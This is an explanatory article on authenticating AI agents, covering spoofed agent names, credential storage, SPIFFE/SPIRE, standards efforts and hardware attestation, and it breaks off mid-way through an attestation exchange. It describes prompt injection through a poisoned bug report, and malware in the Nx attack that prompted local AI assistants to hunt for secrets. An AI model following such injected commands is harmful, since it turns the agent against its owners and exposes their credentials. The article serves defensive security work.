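# Authenticated identity for AI agents: independent identity providers, hardware attestation, access control and their costs

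## What does it mean for an AI agent to prove who it is?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Agents write and publish code, buy things and send messages, and each action goes through a service that has to accept or refuse the request. Part of that decision depends on who or what is asking. To authenticate an agent's identity, the service needs a claim from the agent about itself and evidence that the service can check. Security engineers have long authenticated people and websites, but agents fit neither pattern well, because one person can run hundreds of them, anyone with the files can copy them, and a few lines of text can change how they behave.

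Suppose a company maintains a free software library and uses a coding agent to fix bugs in it. The company distributes the library through a public package registry, such as npm for JavaScript, from which other developers' machines download software automatically. The agent requests permission from the registry to publish version 4.2. If the registry grants it, many strangers will soon be running whatever the agent uploaded.

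Several parties are involved in that request. The *creator* built the agent or the model inside it, and is here an AI company with no connection to the library. The *operator* runs the agent. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the simple case, the library's company is both operator and principal, but if it pays a hosting firm to run the agent, that firm is the operator and the company is only the principal. The registry is the *relying party*, the service that must decide whether to accept the agent's identity and its request. There may also be an *identity provider*, a body or system that checks an agent and issues signed credentials about it, so that the registry doesn't have to rely on claims made by the agent or its creator.

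Identification is the name on a request, such as "release agent of company X". Authentication is proof that the sender has a right to that name. Authorisation is what the named party may do, such as publish one particular library and no other. An agent can prove its name and still have no permission to publish. A request can also carry a valid permission when nobody has established who sent it, as when a thief uses a stolen publishing password.

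### Self-declared names

A name that an agent supplies for itself is weak evidence of its identity. Web software identifies itself in a line of text called the user-agent string, but any program can send any string. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about requests that include the name of an AI system, which an attacker can mimic.

People do exploit this. In *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), DataDome, which sells bot detection, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects training data for Meta, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. Both are small shares of the 7.9 billion AI agent requests that DataDome's network handled in January and February 2026. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at about 2.4% of the requests made under its name. These figures include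 only the fakes that DataDome detected.

DataDome also found that roughly 80% of the sites tested let spoofed agents through, but this more dramatic figure needs some care. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* repeated it in September 2026. DataDome's *AI agent identity crisis* attributes it to the company's own threat researchers, whose results appeared in a report with AWS, Botify and Retail Economics. The traffic report appears to describe the same test, in which the researchers sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 of the world's most visited websites and the majority answered "200 OK".

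That code means that the server delivered the page. Most public web pages are available to anyone, whatever name they give, if any, so the test shows that these sites did not turn the impostor away. It does not show that the false name gave the impostor any access it would otherwise have lacked. A package registry, by contrast, requires a secret before anyone can publish. But a secret can prove a name only if it is clear what the name belongs to.

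### What the name refers to

Suppose the registry has solid proof that the request comes from "the release agent". That phrase could still pick out quite different things.

| The name could mean | In the example | It stops fitting when |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The language model inside the agent, which many other customers also use | The creator retrains or replaces the model |
| A build | The model plus the agent's program, standing instructions and tools | Someone edits the instructions or adds a tool |
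| A running instance | The session that prepared version 4.2 that afternoon | The session ends, or someone copies it |
| An operator | The company or hosting firm that runs the agent | The company changes host |
| A principal | The company that wants the release | The library changes hands |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes similar levels: the model, the configured agent, the running program and the authority a principal has delegated. It places most of the weaknesses at the level of the configured agent. The agent's instructions are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. This leaves the model unchanged, so correctly identifying the model would not help against the attack.

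Chan and colleagues propose naming each instance of an agent. They define an instance by its user and history of interaction, so for a chatbot it is roughly one chat session. A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), compares an instance's name to the number that an operating system gives each running program. The argument for naming instances is that two sessions with the same model can behave differently, because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. If the coding agent read a poisoned bug report in its afternoon session but not in its morning session, the registry would need instance-level names to block the afternoon session and keep dealing with the morning one.

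The ID in the 2024 proposal is a container. It holds an identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance, and attributes such as a document describing the system, a record of past incidents and links to related instances. What counts as "the same agent" then becomes a matter of rules, and Chan and colleagues work through a number of cases:

- *Restarting.* The company saves a session on Friday and reloads it on Monday. They tentatively keep the old ID, since Friday's history still affects what the agent does on Monday.
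- *Copying.* An engineer duplicates a session so that two copies can try different fixes. The copies share a past, but from then on neither need affect the other, so each gets its own ID with a link to the common ancestor.
- *Merging.* Someone combines two sessions into one. The result gets a new ID with links to both, because the originals can go on running beside it.
- *Changing the model.* The system part of the identifier changes if the creator swaps the underlying model. It also changes if a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data), with a link back to the original.

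A change of instructions is harder to classify. The proposal lists the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, as an attribute, so rewriting it would presumably not change the identifier. But the rewrite might change the agent's behavior more than a minor model update would.

These are conventions, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of an instance would work equally well as long as the links to ancestors are kept. But those links are easy to lose. If a user pastes the contents of an old session into a new one, the company running the system will see an agent with no ancestors. The proposal also depends on a company running the system. For agents that people run on their own machines, the paper only sketches an automated service that would issue IDs, and leaves the details to later work.

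A registry probably needs more than one of these names. It needs the principal to decide on the release, because the right to publish belongs to the library's owner. It also needs someone who can be held responsible for damage, since an agent is not a legal entity. Chan and colleagues use "identity binding" to mean authenticating a person or company and linking the agent to them, which can be done without making their name public. The instance matters more afterwards, when an investigator wants to know which session produced a bad release and what else that session did. An ordinary access token is little use for this because it cannot link an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that started them. An ID that could make these links would also make the agent's user easier to track.

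### Keys, certificates and tokens

Whatever the name refers to, strong proof of it usually rests on public-key cryptography. The agent's side generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The private key turns a message *m* into a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. Changing one character of *m* makes the check fail. Nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from the public one.

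A signature shows which key was used to sign, but not whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a party the reader already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given name. Whenever a browser opens a secure website, it relies on a certificate signed by a certificate authority that has identified the site's owner.

Signatures stop an attacker from forging an ID in someone else's name, and an encrypted connection stops anyone from altering a genuine ID on its way to the registry. But an attacker can still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. Preventing this requires tying the ID to the particular agent or to what the agent sends, and the type of credential makes a large difference here.

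A bearer token is a secret that works for anyone who holds it. The registry looks up the token and lets the sender in. The API keys and personal access tokens that developers paste into their tools are bearer tokens, and many never expire. With proof of possession, the credential names a public key, and the sender must sign with the matching private key. The signature usually covers fresh data, so an eavesdropper cannot record and resend it.

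*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses an existing standard for this, DPoP, in a design for coding agents that Ganesan has not yet fully built. A thief who copies a DPoP token cannot use it without the key. Because a thief could also copy a key stored in an ordinary file, the design keeps keys in secure hardware such as a TPM (Trusted Platform Module). Malicious code on the same machine can still try to get the hardware to sign on its behalf, so the design signs only for programs that the system itself launched. Ganesan concedes that this check is weak on some platforms.

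### Credentials in use today

Most agents fall far short of this. Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to, say, a code host or a database, and it usually needs a credential for that service. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that users often put a long-lived key into a configuration file, and the AI application passes the key to the server at startup. The firm found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

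*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined 5,205 open-source repositories and found that 88% of servers require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. OAuth is a protocol that lets a user grant a program limited, short-lived access without sharing a password.

Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential security for agents. His method was rough because a language model read only each project's README file, not its code. About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, which would leave about 3,600 that were. For 26.4% of servers, the model could not tell what type of credential they used. Among the rest, static secrets outnumber OAuth by about six to one, so the broad finding probably holds despite these errors. The 8.5% figure also does not measure proof of possession because, as Ganesan notes, OAuth issues bearer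 tokens by default.

Newer counts support this. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Biometric Update gives 46% for shared keys, from a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the vendor Gravitee. The two shared-key figures are close enough that they may come from the same research, so one does not necessarily confirm the other. When several agents and people share a key, the key does not identify which of them made a request.

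### The Nx theft

In August 2025 attackers did to Nx, a real project, what a thief might do to the company in the example. Nx is a build tool for software projects, with about six million installs a week through npm. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the project's own account of the attack.

Nx had an automatic check that ran with broad permissions and read the title of every proposed code change. An attacker proposed a change whose title contained commands, and the check executed them, which gave the attacker a token for the project's code repository. The attacker used that token to start the publishing pipeline on a doctored branch, where a planted script copied out the npm publishing token. The attacker could then publish as Nx from any machine, and the malicious releases stayed on npm for four hours. The npm token was genuine but carried no information about who was using it. The releases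 lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's normal pipeline attaches, which is how the team knew they had been published outside it, but npm does not block packages without such a record.

Once installed, the malicious releases searched the victim's computer for more secrets and posted what they found to public GitHub repositories. They also prompted AI assistants on the machine to help with the search. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested file, apparently because many of the assistants refused.

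GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 2,349 stolen credentials, about half of them still valid when it checked. In its summary, GitGuardian traces them to 1,079 developer systems, which Ganesan repeats as 1,079 machines. But in the body of its analysis, it counts 1,079 *repositories* with at least one secret in them. Wiz, another security vendor, reports in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that some users had several such repositories. SecurityWeek reported Wiz's estimate of more than 1,700 victims, counted as users. The number of machines is therefore uncertain, though the credential count is more reliable.

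Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. In the meantime, the attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

Nx now publishes through npm's Trusted Publisher system instead of using npm tokens. For each run, the code host issues the project's pipeline a credential that the registry accepts, so there is no long-lived publishing secret to steal. An attacker who can start the pipeline, as this one could, might still try to publish through it. Nx now also requires a person to approve every release with a second authentication factor.

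## How can an identity provider independent of the creator vouch for an agent?

In Nx's new publishing arrangement, the code host already acts as an identity provider, and npm accepts its credentials. An identity provider for AI agents would examine a running program, tie a name to a key the program can use, and sign the result. The company that built the agent doesn't have to take part.

The best-established tools for this are older than AI agents. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for naming running programs, or workloads, and proving those names. SPIRE is software that implements them. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents for agent identity and rated only one entry, SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work, ready for production.

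### Issuing a credential with SPIRE

Suppose the library's company runs its coding agent in a container (a program packaged with the files it needs) on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The company also runs a SPIRE server as the identity provider.

An administrator first enrols the program by writing a registration entry, which according to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* has a name, one or more selectors, and a parent ID. The name might be `spiffe://library-co/release-agent`, where `library-co` is the trust domain, meaning everything this company's server vouches for. The selectors are properties a program must have to receive the name. The parent ID ties the entry to the machine or machines where the program may run.

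*SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives an example with four selectors for a payments service. The machine must belong to a particular AWS security group, and the container must run in the "payments" namespace, use a particular service account, and have started from an image with a particular ID. (Namespaces and service accounts are labels in Kubernetes, a system for running containers.) Our administrator would write similar conditions for releases, including the ID of the approved agent image.

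Next the server checks the machine. SPIRE installs a small background program, or daemon, on every machine. (SPIRE calls this an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) On an AWS machine, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the daemon sends the server an identity document that AWS supplied. The server calls AWS to confirm that the document is valid and look up details such as the machine's tags. On a machine outside the cloud, the evidence might instead be a key stored in a TPM or a one-time token that an administrator supplied at installation.

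If the machine passes, the server sends the daemon only the registration entries for that machine. For each entry, the daemon generates a private key, which never crosses the network, and sends the server a signing request for the matching public key. The server returns a certificate that binds the public key to the name.

The coding agent then starts and requests its identity through a local connection. It presents no password and doesn't have to be configured with its own name. The daemon queries the operating system to identify the calling process, then looks up that process's user account, container image and Kubernetes labels. If these match the selectors for `release-agent`, the daemon hands over the certificate and the key. A different program on the same machine would get either no certificate or one with a different name.

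By default, the certificate lasts one hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx theft still worked a day later, but a SPIRE certificate stolen with its key would normally have expired long before then. A short lifetime helps less against an attacker who stays on the machine or has hijacked the agent through prompt injection, because the selectors still match and the daemon keeps renewing the certificate.

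Finally, the agent connects to the registry using mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. The registry needs a copy of the company's trust bundle, the set of public keys that are authoritative for `library-co`. It accepts the name if all three of these checks succeed:

- Verify(bundle key, certificate), which shows that the company's server issued the certificate
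- current time < expiry time
- Verify(public key in the certificate, connection data), which shows that the sender holds the private key

SPIRE can also issue a JWT (JSON Web Token), a short signed text that a program attaches to a request. A JWT can pass through intermediaries that would break a mutual TLS connection, but anyone who captures one can replay it, so Vega recommends certificates wherever possible.

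The registry now has only a verified name. SPIFFE and SPIRE don't cover permissions, so the registry needs its own record that `release-agent` may publish this library.

The name also doesn't distinguish between two sessions in identical containers on the same machine. Both match the same entry, and the daemon gives both the same stored certificate, so the registry could not use it to tell the afternoon session from the morning one. Whether SPIRE can distinguish thousands of simultaneous instances, as Otsuka and colleagues say workload identity does, depends on how narrowly the administrator writes the entries. The selectors also describe the container, while the language model probably runs on the creator's servers, in which case SPIRE would have checked the program that calls the model but not the model itself.

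### What a stranger can conclude

All this works inside one company, where every service can get the same trust bundle, but the registry is outside the company. By default, a SPIRE server signs its own certificate, so an impostor could set up another server and call its trust domain `library-co`. The registry needs a reason to believe that a given set of keys belongs to the library's owner. The main arrangements for agent identity handle this problem in different ways.

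| Arrangement | What the issuer checks | What a stranger can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workload identity, such as SPIRE inside one company | The machine and the program, against entries the company wrote | Nothing, without a trustworthy copy of the company's keys |
| Federated certificate authorities, where organisations accept each other's keys | The same, each for its own programs | An organisation the stranger chose to recognise vouches for this program |
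| Web Bot Auth, where an agent's provider signs its requests | No outside check on the program | The request came from that provider |
| Decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials | Whatever the credential's issuer decided to check | The sender controls a key, and a named issuer made certain claims about its holder |

With *federation*, each organisation keeps its own certificate authority and publishes its trust bundle at a web address. The registry downloads the bundle and refreshes it as the keys change. But SPIFFE requires a secure link between each trust domain and the address of its bundle, which normally means a person configures the pair. A package registry could ask library owners to do this in their account settings. The link would then be only as reliable as the account's login, and small projects would have to run an identity server. Accepting a few large issuers, as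 npm does with code hosts, is easier for the registry.

*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a naming system that would make the keys easier to find. Every agent's name begins with a trust root, normally the internet domain of the organisation that vouches for it, and that organisation publishes its keys at a standard location on the domain. A service can store the keys and check later credentials without contacting the issuer each time. A service that accepts Acme's agents doesn't have to accept agents from Acme's partners.

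Rodriguez compares a trust root to an authority that issues passports, which makes the scheme sound a little more independent than it is. In his design, the trust root also operates the infrastructure its agents run on, or delegates that work, so a trust root such as Acme will often vouch for agents it runs itself. This helps a service confirm that it is dealing with Acme, but it doesn't give the service an independent assessment of Acme's agents.

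*Web Bot Auth* is a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An agent's provider signs the agent's web requests, and a site checks the signatures. This addresses the impersonation that DataDome measured, because an impostor can't produce OpenAI's signature. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that the fraud-prevention company Seon already uses the protocol to verify agents' providers. The article also notes that the protocol does not establish whether a user authorised a particular action.

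A valid signature from the coding agent's provider would show the registry only that the request came from a service with perhaps thousands of customers, any of whom could have asked it to publish version 4.2. The provider is often also the agent's creator, in which case Web Bot Auth gives the receiving service an authenticated statement from the creator but no independent check of it. The Agent Card in Google's A2A protocol, a file that describes an agent's skills and login requirements, has the same limitation. A publisher may sign its card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party confirms the contents.

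With *decentralised identifiers* (DIDs), the holder creates an identifier and proves control of it with a key, without depending on a central identity provider. A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement about the holder, for instance that a particular company owns the agent. The holder keeps its credentials in a digital wallet and presents whichever ones a service requires. With some cryptographic methods, it can prove one fact from a credential while hiding the rest.

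According to Otsuka and colleagues, the company Indicio issues verifiable credentials directly to agents, and in March 2026 the Decentralized Identity Foundation received a specification called MCP-I that applies the approach to MCP. But a DID alone shows only that the sender controls a key, which anyone can generate. Any further information about the agent comes from its credentials, and the registry still has to decide which issuers to trust. A draft scheme for agents, did:trail, includes a category for self-signed identities, which are cryptographically signed but still self-declared.

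Otsuka and colleagues also describe a design that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the DID's public document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would be valuable if someone trustworthy compared the hash with the model actually running. If the operator reports the hash and no one checks it, the registry has to trust that the report is accurate.

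### What independence buys

A creator benefits when services admit its agents, so it has a reason to describe them favourably. It can also make honest mistakes or lose its keys. An independent issuer can catch some of these problems, but it is another party that can be wrong.

An independent issuer reduces the risk of accepting a creator's false claims only when it checks them. Let *p* be the probability that a claim from the creator is false, *m* the probability that the issuer's check misses a false claim, and *f* the probability that the issuer signs something false through its own error, dishonesty or loss of keys. A registry that takes the creator's word accepts a false claim with probability *p*. If it relies on the issuer instead, the probability is roughly *pm* + *f*, provided these failures are rare and unrelated. With invented values of *p* = 1%, *m* = 10% and *f* = 0.1%, the risk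 falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the issuer copies the creator's claims without checking them, *m* = 1 and the risk rises to 1.1%.

Each party in the SPIRE example can still make some false statements:

- *The creator* can't get a certificate for `release-agent`, because it has neither a matching program on an approved machine nor the server's signing key. It can still lie about the model. If it advertises one model and quietly serves a cheaper one, the container stays the same and SPIRE's checks pass.
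- *The operator* can put any program behind the name. The company's administrator writes the entries and could register a simple script, or an employee's own session, as the release agent. What the company can't do is obtain a certificate from somebody else's trust domain.
- *The issuer* can sign a certificate for an impostor or for a program that doesn't exist. Here the issuer and the operator are the same company, which matters little to the registry because the company owns the library anyway. If a hosting firm filled both roles, the firm could publish releases in the company's name without its knowledge.
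- *The cloud host* can vouch for the wrong machine, since the SPIRE server relies on AWS's answer. It also controls the layers beneath the operating system, so in principle it could copy private keys or feed the daemon false details about a process. Hardware evidence at enrolment is meant to leave less room for this.

An issuer can therefore be a good source for one claim and a poor source for another. The library's company is the best authority on whether it wanted a release, but it would be a bad one on whether its own agent had passed a safety review.

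### One company in every role

Large cloud companies are well placed to issue identities because they already control the machines agents run on. According to AWS's *Understanding agent identities*, AWS automatically creates and manages a workload identity for each agent a customer deploys through AgentCore Runtime, its hosting service for agents. Customers who host their agents elsewhere can create one manually.

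According to Biometric Update, a newer AWS preview gives each workload its own verifiable identity, based on evidence from the AWS service that runs it. This makes it easier to tell apart programs that share an IAM role, a named set of permissions. Customers can write access rules for individual agents and see in AWS's activity log which agent took each action. The agents can also identify themselves to outside services with JWTs or certificates that follow the SPIFFE specification. The preview covers AgentCore and Amazon's Kubernetes service.

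The outward-facing part builds on an existing AWS feature. AWS (2026) announced in August that workloads in its European Sovereign Cloud region can authenticate to outside services with short-lived JWTs instead of long-term credentials. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports from the company's re:Invent 2026 conference that AWS IAM for Agents will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. This may well be the previewed system under its product name.

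For the package registry, an AWS credential has an advantage over one from the library company's own SPIRE server, because AWS is independent of the operator and one set of AWS keys would cover many customers. The registry would still need to know which AWS account belongs to the library's owner.

If the cloud company also built the coding agent and its model, the credential would still keep out ordinary thieves and other customers. It would also still be decent evidence that the request came from the library company's account, because that claim is about a customer and the cloud company has little to gain from forging a release.

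But if the cloud company certifies something about its own agent, such as that it runs a particular, unmodified version of the company's model, the registry is again relying on the creator's word. In the calculation above, *m* is close to 1 for a deliberate falsehood. The failures are also no longer unrelated, since one dishonest insider or one deep breach could alter the model, the machine and the credential together. A separate team inside the company might still catch honest mistakes. To check anything more, the registry would need evidence from a signer that the cloud company doesn't control.

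### Where the standards stand

The IETF's main effort in this area is the WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group. One problem it addresses is that mutual TLS identifies only the next machine in the connection. If the release agent's request passes through a company gateway, the registry receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A WIMSE proof token travels with the request and, like DPoP, requires the agent to prove that it holds a private key. The agent signs the type of request, its destination, the time and a random number, so the registry can verify the original sender.

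The AIMS draft combines these proof tokens with SPIFFE certificates and OAuth into a design for AI agents, and links each agent to a human or organisational owner. AIMS is an individual submission to the working group, so the IETF has not endorsed it. In the version that Otsuka and colleagues examined in April 2026, the security considerations section still read "TODO Security". They also report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, which is good evidence that the combination is practical to operate, but not that it stops attacks.

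In the United States, work centres on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible NCCoE project. Candidate standards include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE/SPIRE, and one proposed use case is agents that develop and deploy software. The initial work would cover only agents inside enterprises and exclude "external agents from untrusted sources". It would help the library's company manage its release agent but leave much of the registry's problem unaddressed.

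NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* puts the number at over 600. Galluzzo said the NCCoE has since decided to look at consumer-facing agents too. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that these are harder because a service has little or no control over a consumer's agent and may mistake it for the consumer if the consumer has given it their password. The NCCoE has also published a summary of the responses. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still invites comments, with no fixed deadline.

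Galluzzo described the respondents as divided between "evolutionary" and "revolutionary" approaches, with more favoring the evolutionary one. Biometric Update gives no figures for the split, and the people who write to NIST are not a random sample. Some presumably sell products based on existing standards.

NIST leans towards adapting existing standards. In its view, most of the trouble with agents so far comes from old mistakes, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, that established standards already address. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, similarly described agentic AI as an evolution rather than a new paradigm in comments published in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

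Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, argue for replacement. They would give every agent a DID and a set of verifiable credentials covering its origin, capabilities and security, with a shared system for enforcing policy on top. They have several objections to existing login protocols such as OAuth and SAML:

- An online shop might run thousands of shopping assistants that each exist for a few minutes, and issuing and cancelling their tokens could overwhelm the system.
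- An agent at one company has no built-in way to establish trust with an agent at another.
- When an agent passes work to sub-agents, OAuth gives no clear record of how much of the user's authority each one received.

The objection about volume is the weakest of these, because SPIRE already automates hourly credential replacement and Vega describes adding servers to handle hundreds of thousands of machines. SPIFFE federation partly solves the problem of trust between companies, but it requires manual setup. DIDs don't remove the need to choose which issuers to trust.

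The objection about sub-agents is much stronger. Otsuka and colleagues, who also want agent identity designed from first principles, rate authentication as the most mature part of the field, but they found no production-ready standard that traces authority through several agents back to a person. On that evidence, the registry could identify the release agent with existing tools, and there is a case for a new one only when the release agent hands the job to another agent.

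## How does hardware show what software an agent is running?

SPIRE's checks depend on accurate information from the operating system and the cloud host. *Remote attestation* gets its evidence from a chip instead. The chip signs a report of the software the machine has loaded, using a key that the agent's creator and the cloud host normally don't hold. A remote party then checks the signature.

A company might want hardware attestation as well as a certificate because an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026, *Who Governs the Machine?*).

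### Protecting a key and reporting on software

Security chips can stop anyone from copying a private key, and they can report what software a machine has loaded. The same chip often does both, so the two functions are easy to confuse.

A chip can protect a key, as in Ganesan's design, by generating it internally and never releasing it. Programs send the chip data and get back a signature, which contains no information about the program that requested it.

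The chip signs measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of programs and settings taken as the machine loads them. The signed measurements can show the registry that some machine loaded the approved agent, but not who owns that machine or whether a given request came from it.

Authentication and attestation use separate keys. According to *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues), an internet standard for attestation messages, users and service operators set up authentication keys, while manufacturers set up attestation keys in each device. The registry needs a signature from each key and proof that the two keys belong together.

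### How a TPM records a start-up

A TPM has a small set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend one, by giving the TPM a new measurement *m*, which the TPM combines with the old contents:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

Here || joins two values end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The final value depends on the exact sequence of components that the machine loaded (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*).

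Suppose a machine loads a bootloader, then the operating system's kernel, then the coding agent. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy function in which H(*a* || *b*) is the last three digits of 7*a* + *b*. The register starts at zero.

| Component | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with an altered kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 312 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
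| Kernel | 845 | 029 | 631 | 815 |
| Coding agent | 207 | 410 | 207 | 912 |

The coding agent is identical in both cases, but the register ends at 912 instead of 410. Someone who expects 410 knows that some part of the start-up differed, and can check the machine's log of the separate measurements to find that it was the kernel. Editing the log wouldn't help an attacker, because the edited entries would no longer produce the value in the register.

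The choice of H matters because an attacker can choose an input that gives the toy function the result they want. If they control the altered kernel, they could report 705 as the agent's measurement, and since 7 × 815 + 705 = 6410, the register would return to 410. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for SHA-256.

The altered kernel could also run a malicious agent and report the approved agent's measurement, 207. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's description of how remote attestation works, points out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself but relies on other software to supply them. To limit what that software can falsify, each component measures the next one before starting it, so the bootloader records the kernel's measurement, 631, before the kernel starts. The kernel can falsify later measurements, but it can't remove its own.

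The first code to run has nothing beneath it to measure it, so whoever checks the report has to trust what the manufacturer says about it. This code is usually stored in read-only memory and is part of the root of trust.

When a remote party asks for evidence, the TPM produces a *quote*, a signature over the register values and some fresh data. The TPM signs these values whether the software is good or bad and doesn't block either, so whoever reads the quote has to reject bad software.

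### Shutting out the machine's owner

A TPM records what a machine loads but doesn't hide running programs from the machine's owner. On a rented machine, the cloud host controls the *hypervisor*, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. The hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs, including any private keys there.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by encrypting the memory and having the processor enforce the boundary. *PAL\*M* (2026), which presents a method for attesting properties of large AI models, describes several designs. Intel's older SGX protects a region of memory inside one application. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential VM*, so an operator can run an ordinary operating system in it without rewriting anything. The hypervisor still starts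 and schedules the confidential VM and can shut it down, but can't read the data in its memory.

The hypervisor also supplies the VM's initial contents, so it could try to start a doctored one. The launch measurement is the protection against that. In TDX, the hypervisor asks for a new VM and a separate Intel component, the TDX module, measures the contents as it creates the VM. On AMD chips, a security processor issues the equivalent report. In simplified form, both come to this:

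report = Sign(chip's key, launch measurement || user data)

Software inside the VM chooses the user data, and this small field turns out to do much of the work in agent identity.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the checks a recipient should make. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer through a chain of certificates. The measurement must match a reference value that the recipient trusts. The report must also contain the recipient's *nonce*, an unpredictable number sent for this one exchange. Otherwise, an attacker could resend an old report from before the machine was compromised.

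The launch measurement covers only what was in the VM at the start. If the VM then loads a kernel, an agent and a model, something inside it has to measure those too. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that combines the two technologies. AMD's hardware measures a small program called the trusted monitor. The monitor contains a virtual TPM, which records each later component in the same way as the registers above. The VM also stops booting if a component doesn't match the reference value stored in the monitor.

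### Adding the GPU

Language models mostly run on GPUs, and an ordinary confidential VM leaves the GPU's memory open to the hypervisor. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode to protect that memory, with its own attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, describes how a verifier checks the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report and certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions, downloads the expected measurements for those versions from an NVIDIA service, and compares them with those in the report. If they match, it accepts the GPU as genuine, in confidential mode and in an expected state.

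The registry would now have one report for the processor and another for the GPU, but nothing to show that they came from the same computer. An operator could attach the report of a well-configured GPU in one rack to an agent that uses an unprotected GPU in another. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a fix in which software in the VM puts NVIDIA's report into the user data of the Intel report. Omega puts in a hash of the GPU's report instead. Either way, the processor's signature then covers both reports. The software in the VM must also send the model's work only to that GPU. For this, Omega sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU it has checked.

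The GPU check doesn't identify the model. NVIDIA's reference values describe drivers and firmware, so software in the VM has to hash the model's weights separately and add the result to the evidence. If the coding agent calls a model on its creator's servers, the company's attested machine contains only the program that makes the call. SPIRE has the same limit. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, warns that an agent's memory services, tools and links to other agents may also lie outside the protected boundary, even when the model runs inside it.

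### From challenge to verdict

RFC 9334, on Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), provides a common vocabulary for the roles in remote attestation but does not specify protocols. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* evaluates that evidence, and the *relying party*, here the registry, acts on the result. An *endorser*, usually a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's hardware, and a *reference value provider* publishes the expected measurements.

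Suppose the library's company runs the coding agent and an open-weight model in one confidential VM with a GPU, and the registry accepts releases only from approved builds. An exchange could go as follows.

1. The agent asks to publish version 4.2. The registry passes it a nonce from the verifier.
2. Software in the VM generates a new key pair and collects the GPU's report. It then requests a report from the processor, with the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the new public key as user data.
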